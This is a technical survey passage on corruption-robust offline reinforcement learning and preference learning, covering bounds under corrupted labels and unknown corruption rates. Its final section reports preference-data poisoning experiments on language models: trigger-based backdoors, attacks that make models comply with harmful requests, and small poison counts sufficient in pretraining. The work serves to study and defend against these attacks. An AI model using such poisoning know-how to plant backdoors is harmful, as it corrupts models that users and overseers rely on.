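A bound that grows with the number of features, d, is useless when the learner has more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. The dataset records a reward at every step, and an adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the trajectories.

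Under uniform coverage, value iteration still works with a regression method suited to sparse problems. The corruption term is of order H³s√ε/ξ, with no power of d. Single-policy coverage is harder, where value iteration has to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each action's value.

The true and estimated parameters differ in at most 2s features. If the learner knew which ones, it could penalize uncertainty about those alone. Since it doesn't, it has to assume the worst set of 2s features separately for each state and action. Suppose s = 5 and each action switches on one of 10,000 features, all equally common in the data. With the right ten features known, only one action in 1,000 would need a penalty. Without that knowledge, every action needs one, so the average penalty is 1,000 times larger. (The paper's own example uses features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. It is less convincing,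 because there the squared penalty at most doubles.)

Value iteration needs a penalty everywhere because it chooses the policy after estimating the values, so the policy favors overestimated actions. The paper replaces value iteration with an actor–critic method, which fixes the policy before evaluating it.

1. The critic takes the current policy and finds the lowest starting value that is consistent with the data, using parameters with at most s nonzero entries.
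2. The actor shifts probability toward actions that the critic rates highly.
3. The two steps repeat, about as many times as there are trajectories.

The critic needs to be pessimistic only about the overall value of one known policy, so one set of features must account for all of that policy's actions together. With enough data, the loss is of order H³√(κsε). The corresponding bound for ordinary value iteration has d in place of s, which makes it about 45 times larger when d = 10,000 and s = 5.

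This √ε result relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. The introduction gives the same rate for a faster regression method, but Theorem 5.4 proves only ε^(1/4). Even with the faster method, the critic has to search for parameters with few nonzero entries, and the paper gives no polynomial-time algorithm for this search.

The paper does not treat preferences, but the single-step case with corrupted labels looks easier. Suppose the entries of the feature difference x are at most 1 in size, and the absolute entries of θ⋆ add up to at most B. Maximum likelihood under that limit is a convex problem. The earlier curvature argument then gives, for Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆,

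γΔᵀΣ̂Δ ≤ 2B(ε + C√(log(d/δ)/n)).

The bound now depends only logarithmically on the number of features. With 10,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, sampling noise adds about 0.17 to the data-weighted error before constants, compared with √(d/n) = 1 in the ordinary bound. Combining this bound with pessimism should give a corruption loss of order √(κBε/γ) under single-policy coverage. Multi-step problems would still need a planner like the one above.

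### Measuring corruption in nonlinear models

Ye and Yang let the learner estimate values with any suitable class of functions, such as neural networks. The class must contain the best policy's value function and the result of one step of exact planning from any next-step values. The dataset again records rewards. The adversary acts during data collection, so a false transition affects the rest of the trajectory.

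Their measure of corruption takes into account how much the adversary changes, as well as how often. Let 𝒯g(s, a) be the expected reward of action a in state s plus the expected value g of the next state. If the adversary interferes with record i, the same calculation under the altered rewards and transitions gives 𝒯_i g(s, a). The corruption of the record at that step is

ζ_i = 𝒯g(s_i, a_i) − 𝒯_i g(s_i, a_i).

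The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of |ζ_i| over all records and steps. Suppose, as in the earlier planning example, that an action has a 60% chance of leading to a state worth 1 and otherwise leads to a state worth 0, and that an adversary lowers this chance to 40%. Each such change adds 0.2 to ζ. If the adversary changes one step in each of 1,000 records, out of 100,000 in total, then ζ = 200 and ζ/n is 0.2%, although ε is 1%.

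### Uncertainty weighting

In ordinary least squares, a total corruption of ζ can increase the squared error over the dataset by up to order ζ, so the confidence set's radius grows like √ζ. Ye and Yang give less weight to records that the rest of the data provide little information about. They build on *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022), which uses such weights for learners that collect their own data.

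Let z_i be the state and action in record i. Its uncertainty U_i is the largest possible value, over pairs of functions f and f′ in the class, of

|f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √(λ + Σ_j w_j(f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²).

U_i is large when two functions can agree on most of the data and still disagree about record i. The record's weight in the regression is w_i = min(1, b/U_i), where b is a constant. Because the weights depend on one another, the algorithm starts with all of them at 1 and recomputes them until none changes by more than a factor of two.

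Suppose every action has its own value and b = 0.1. An action with 100 or more records keeps its full weight. For an action with 25 records, the exact weight is 0.25, so those records count as about six. The weights therefore limit the damage from changes concentrated on rare actions.

The product w_iU_i never exceeds b, so corruption adds at most order bζ to the radius, instead of √ζ. Choosing b in proportion to 1/ζ keeps the radius about as small as on clean data. The learner then runs pessimistic value iteration with the weighted regression.

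The corruption term in the final bound is ζ/n times a coverage coefficient for the best policy. In the example with separate values, the weights cancel from this coefficient. If the best policy always picks an action that makes up a share q of the data, the coefficient is 1/q. A corruption level of ζ/n = ε then adds a term of order ε/q to the bound, compared with √(ε/q) in the earlier bounds for strong contamination.

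In general the weights do not cancel, and the coefficient can be hard to interpret. Ye and Yang remove them by assuming a well-explored dataset. For any two functions in the class, the average squared difference over the data must be at least C_F times the square of their largest difference anywhere. The bound is then

gap ≤ Õ(H√(log 𝒩/(C_F n)) + ζ/(C_F n)),

where 𝒩 measures the size of the class. For linear models this assumption amounts to uniform coverage, and *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* lists the result under that heading. The claim of single-policy coverage therefore holds only for the version with the weights still in it.

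The matching lower bound is for linear MDPs. Its proof adapts the construction of Zhang and colleagues to show that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order ζ/(C_F n), even if it is given ζ. At the best possible coverage, C_F is of order 1/d and both bounds are of order dζ/n. The paper proves no lower bound for particular nonlinear classes, such as neural networks.

In experiments on three simulated robots, Ye and Yang replaced the exact uncertainty with the disagreement among ten neural networks. They corrupted either the rewards or the transitions, at random or adversarially. The weighted method beat the same method without weights in all 12 settings and roughly doubled the average return, from 1,084 to 2,213. About two thirds of the gain came from one robot, Halfcheetah.

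### What a preference version would need

Mandal and colleagues write that their uniform-coverage algorithm could use Ye and Yang's planner, but they don't prove a bound for this extension. It is plausible because their algorithm estimates one reward and plans for it once.

Their methods for weaker coverage are harder to extend, because they search for the least favorable reward by descent on the optimal value, which is convex when rewards are linear in θ. With nonlinear rewards, the search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. The confidence set may not be convex either. If a response's reward is θ² and the labels show that it is about 1, then θ can be near 1 or −1 but not near 0. Averaging two parameters in the set, as the algorithms do with their iterates, can then give one outside the set.

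Nika and colleagues point to two other obstacles. The first is that the measure ζ compares rewards and transitions step by step, whereas a preference label compares two whole trajectories. The second is that they know of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method for rewards beyond generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

Both obstacles look surmountable under strong coverage. A learner could measure corrupted labels by ε and false transitions by ζ. It could also replace maximum likelihood with the squared loss of SquareχPO, which already covers general policy classes in single-step problems. By the earlier argument for that loss, the average squared error in win probabilities is then of order ε for any finite class of reward functions, given plentiful data. If the comparisons are also well explored, with a constant C_R for reward differences between whole trajectories,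 the total loss should be of order

√ε/(γ√C_R) + ζ/(C_F n).

Nobody appears to have published a theorem covering this combination. Mandal and colleagues still list general reward models as future work in the July 2026 version of their paper, and they know of no suitable planner for nonlinear models under weaker coverage.

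## Are the bounds informative, and what if the corrupted fraction is unknown?

When 1% of the labels are corrupted, many of the published bounds exceed the largest loss any policy could have. Most of the methods also need a value for ε, the corrupted fraction, which nobody can observe directly in a real dataset.

### The bounds in numbers

Suppose there are d = 10 features of length at most 1, κ is 2, ε is 1% and data are unlimited. If θ⋆ has length at most B = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2. The corruption term in Theorem 6.1 of Zhou and colleagues, the bound for pessimistic reward learning under single-policy coverage, is then

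√(dκ) · √ε/γ = √20 × 0.1 × 5.09 ≈ 2.3.

At B = 5, 1/γ rises from 5.09 to 150, and the term is 67, while the reward range is 10. These figures exclude the theorem's constant C, whose value the paper doesn't state. One known factor in C, the 2√3 from the step that introduces κ, would alone raise 2.3 to 7.9.

Some of the excess comes from the proof. Dropping the factor √d and bounding the effect of altered labels more carefully, as described earlier, together give a bound of 2√κ · √(2Bε/γ) with unlimited data and all constants included.

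| Bound at ε = 1% | B = 1 (range 2) | B = 5 (range 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage, κ = 2, Theorem 6.1 without C | 2.3 | 67 |
| Single-policy coverage, κ = 2, with both changes | 0.90 | 11 |
| Uniform coverage, ξ = 0.1, Theorem 6.2 without C | 0.51 | 15 |

The last row uses the best coverage possible with ten features, ξ = 1/d. Its constant is 2 when data are unlimited, so the full values are 1.0 and 30.

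All of these numbers rely on the assumption that feature differences have length at most 1, which Zhou and colleagues make for simplicity. But two feature vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart. Allowing for that replaces B with 2B inside γ and changes the first row to 4.3 and about 9,900.

The multi-step bounds of Mandal and colleagues are even looser. With H = d = 10, their assumptions allow total rewards from about −32 to 32, a range of 63. At ε = 1%, the bound is 132 in Proposition 4.5 and 316 in Proposition 5.4, even with the coverage and curvature factors set to 1. The bound in Proposition 3.5 is about 780,000 at ξ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, mostly because of the factor e^(2L).

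### What a bound larger than the range still tells the reader

A bound of 2.3 on a loss that cannot exceed 2 gives no information about how a particular policy will perform, but the loss can still be small. In the simplest problem with κ = 2, half of the comparisons are between B and A. An adversary who controls 1% of all labels can therefore lower B's win rate by 2 percentage points, which can make a reward advantage of at most about 0.08 look like a tie.

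The bound from Theorem 6.1 is informative only when it is below the reward range. If we leave out C, this requires ε to be below 0.77% at B = 1, or below 0.022% (about one label in 4,500) at B = 5. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the range at B = 1 requires ε to be below 0.008%.

It also shows when more data stop helping much. The main sampling term in Theorem 6.1 equals the corruption term when (d + log(1/δ))/n = ε, which for δ = 5% happens at about 1,300 comparisons. Beyond that, a learner gains more from cleaner labels, or from comparisons that cover the target policy better, than from more comparisons of the same kind.

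For ten features, B = 1 and the best possible uniform coverage, the order-dε lower bound gives an unavoidable loss of about 0.05, and the upper bound is 1.0. The worst-case loss could be anywhere in that twentyfold range.

### Who supplies ε?

Most of the guarantees assume the learner knows ε or a related number. Mandal and colleagues trim records according to ε, pessimistic reward learning uses it to set the width of the confidence set, and SquareχPO uses it to choose β. Trim-K needs an upper bound on the number of flips, and rDPO needs the rate of random flips. Only ordinary maximum likelihood under uniform coverage and plain DPO under all-policy coverage need no such number.

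Most of these guarantees need only an upper limit on the corrupted fraction, but using a limit makes the learner more cautious. In the earlier example of pessimism under corruption, B is worth 0.5, only 1% of the comparisons involve C, and C's estimated reward is 0.85. A learner that allows for ε = 0.2% picks B. This choice avoids a loss of 0.5 if an adversary produced C's score and C is worth 0, but gives up 0.35 if the labels are clean.

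Checking a sample of labels would rarely reveal the corrupted fraction ε. Suppose trusted raters disagree with honest labels 25% of the time. Reversing 1% of the labels at random raises the disagreement to 25.5%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would require relabeling about 30,000 comparisons and knowing the honest rate of 25% exactly.

Limiting how many labels each annotator contributes is more practical. If no annotator supplies more than 50 of 50,000 labels, then ε = 1% covers up to ten dishonest annotators, an assumption a data supplier can at least discuss.

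In practice, people often tune the assumed corrupted fraction. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. For the methods that remove or reverse a fixed share of suspicious labels, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. The share that works best on a benchmark may not be the share of labels that are wrong.

### No method can adapt to every ε

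Could a cleverer method work out ε from the data? Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't without full coverage. Their Theorem 3.4 concerns any method whose loss goes to zero on clean data as the dataset grows. For every ε up to one half, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which an adversary makes this method lose at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/4. (The proof assumes a large dataset, which the statement leaves out.)

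The proof compares two worlds that produce the same data. Here they are for ε = 1%.

1. In the dataset, 1% of the records show action 1, which always paid 1. The rest show action 2, which paid 1 half the time.
2. In world one, the data are clean, so action 1 is the better choice. A method that learns from clean data has to pick it.
3. In world two, action 1 never pays, and the adversary has rewritten every record of it. The same method sees the same data, picks action 1 and loses 1/2.

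Knowing that ε is either 0 or exactly 1% doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the data fit both cases. A pessimistic method that allows for 1% corruption picks action 2 and loses 1/2 in world one instead. This is consistent with its guarantee, because action 1 has κ = 100, which makes a bound of order √(κε) as large as the reward range. The learner can still use a value for ε to identify which policies the data cover too thinly to trust.

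Here, "without full coverage" means that the smallest eigenvalue ξ is no larger than ε. It is still positive, because both actions appear in the data. When ξ is well above ε, Zhang and colleagues' method can be run without knowing either number, provided that its regression routine can too.

The theorem is about recorded rewards, but a similar construction works for preferences. Let A and B be worth 0, and let 98% of the comparisons be between B and A and 2% between C and A. In world one, the labels are clean and C is worth 1, so C wins 73% of its comparisons. In world two, C is worth −1 and would win 27%, but the adversary reverses enough of its losses to raise this to 73%, which takes 46% of the labels on C, or 0.92% of the dataset. The data then look the same in both worlds, so a method that can learn from clean data picks C in both, and in world two it loses 1, half of the reward range.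 The honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the adversary changes only labels, so the impossibility carries over to preference learning under strong contamination.

The same is true of plain DPO, although its bound doesn't require ε. In this example κ_Π is about 26, and at B = β = 1 the bound is larger than the reward range. The construction doesn't apply to Huber contamination, which cannot concentrate on C. It also doesn't apply to a learner who can request new comparisons and ask about C more often, but offline learning doesn't allow this.

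### A wrongly guessed budget

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed budget for Trim-K is wrong. They reused the three datasets of 6,000 comparisons from their smaller tests, reversed 20% of the labels with the targeted attack, and trained with assumed budgets from 0% to 32%. The table gives the average KL divergence from clean DPO over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Assumed budget | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
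|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| | 16% | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| | 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Helpful–harmless | 0% | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| | 16% | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| | 32% | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| | 16% | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| | 32% | 0.060 | 0.029 |

With the penalty on distance from the starting policy, the guess for K hardly mattered. Raising the trimmed fraction from zero to 32% improved the result by 8% on the Stanford data, 5% on UltraFeedback and 1% on the helpful–harmless data. Without the penalty, trimming made results worse at nearly every budget, including budgets above the true corruption rate of 20%. The method still works with a wrong K mainly because trimming contributes little to its performance.

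Yang and colleagues also chose the budget K by checking which value brought the policy closest to clean DPO on held-out prompts. Only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets were as large as the true attack, and most of those chosen for the versions without the penalty were zero. A real learner couldn't run this check because it requires a policy trained on clean labels. The attack was the same for every K, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew the budget could do.

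### How often do people's labels disagree?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the corresponding figure for the benchmark's authors and recruited experts was 8.5%.

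Across all the MultiPref comparisons, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes. The ranking of the six language models, which averages over many comparisons, stayed the same under most of these rules. But methods like DPO learn from individual labels, so they don't benefit from this averaging.

None of these percentages is an estimate of ε, because honest people sometimes disagree under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose everyone shares the same rewards and the better response in each pair wins 82% of individual votes. Leaving ties aside, when two pairs of raters are each unanimous, they would name opposite winners about 9% of the time, even with no errors or adversary.

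Corruption also may not show up as disagreement between annotators. If each pair has only one label, there is no other label for it to disagree with. Even with several labels per pair, dishonest annotators who coordinate will agree with one another.

Some disagreement comes from real differences between people. When it does, no single reward describes everyone, and which labels count as wrong depends on whose preferences the policy should follow. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates errors from real differences when annotators also grade each response. Preferring a response graded "normal" to one graded "good" is an error, because the label contradicts the grades. Two people differ in judgment if they agree on the winner but one grades the loser "normal" and the other grades it "bad". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences stay ill-defined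 even when annotators follow a structured protocol.

Honest mistakes can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that the same person labels differently as annotation conditions change. If tired raters all begin to favor short answers, their errors are concentrated on one feature, answer length. The effect is closer to strong contamination than to random flipping, even though no adversary is involved.

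Yeh and Li's results suggest that labels that look wrong often aren't simply reversed. They used six public reward models to find labels that most of the models rejected, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. On a safety dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 when they removed those labels and 3.2 when they reversed them. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped. Reversing did help on the helpful–harmless data, where the average score was 6.0 without cleaning, 7.3 with removal and 7.0 with reversal.

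### What poisoned preferences do to language models

Poisoning experiments use real language models and a known share of bad data. Most plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models in *PoisonBench*. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make a model mention a particular brand or political topic. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by less than 1 percentage point for one model and by 82 points for another. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data. The theory can explain differences this large between models trained on the same pairs only through features that nobody has written down.

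*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that reverses preferences on prompts containing a trigger, so that models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs made the attack succeed every time on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had little effect when training instead used a separate reward model and optimized the policy against it.

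This doesn't show that learning a reward first is safer, because the same 5% succeeded once the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier imitation-learning stage. That stage produces the starting policy, which the theory takes as given. SquareχPO's protection, for example, depends on the adversary being unable to make a bad response more likely under the starting policy, but this attack does that.

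In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favored responses that were negative about AI. After DPO, the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's response rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for another, but the behavior carried over only partly to new prompts. In a linear model, learning from one pair affects other pairs to the extent that they share features, but a neural network can also memorize individual pairs.

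A pretraining result appears to contradict the theory's use of a corrupted fraction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training data. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a result that the number of comparisons an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the dataset.

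The two findings are compatible if the clean data contain nothing about the trigger. The attacker then controls all the evidence about it, whatever the dataset's size, as when an adversary writes every label on a rare response. But an attacker who wants to change ordinary behavior must outweigh the clean comparisons, whose number grows with the dataset.

The suboptimality gap that the theorems bound can also be small for a policy with a backdoor, because the gap is an average over prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, losing the whole reward range of 2 on those prompts adds only 0.000002 to the gap. A guarantee for triggered prompts alone would require clean data that cover them, and no such data exist.

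Several assumptions fail in these experiments. The features are not fixed or known, because training changes the network's internal representation and can create a new feature that detects the trigger. Yang and colleagues note a related problem for Trim-K, whose impact scores stay constant during training only for log-linear policies. There is also no reason to expect the true reward to be linear in the features the network learns. MultiPref's annotators may not share a single reward, in which case the preference model is wrong even without an attack. Because these attacks change prompts or responses as well as labels, the theorems of Zhou and colleagues, which cover only corrupted labels, wouldn't apply even to a linear model. Mandal and colleagues allow altered records, but they leave the effect of corruption on fine-tuning large language models to future work.
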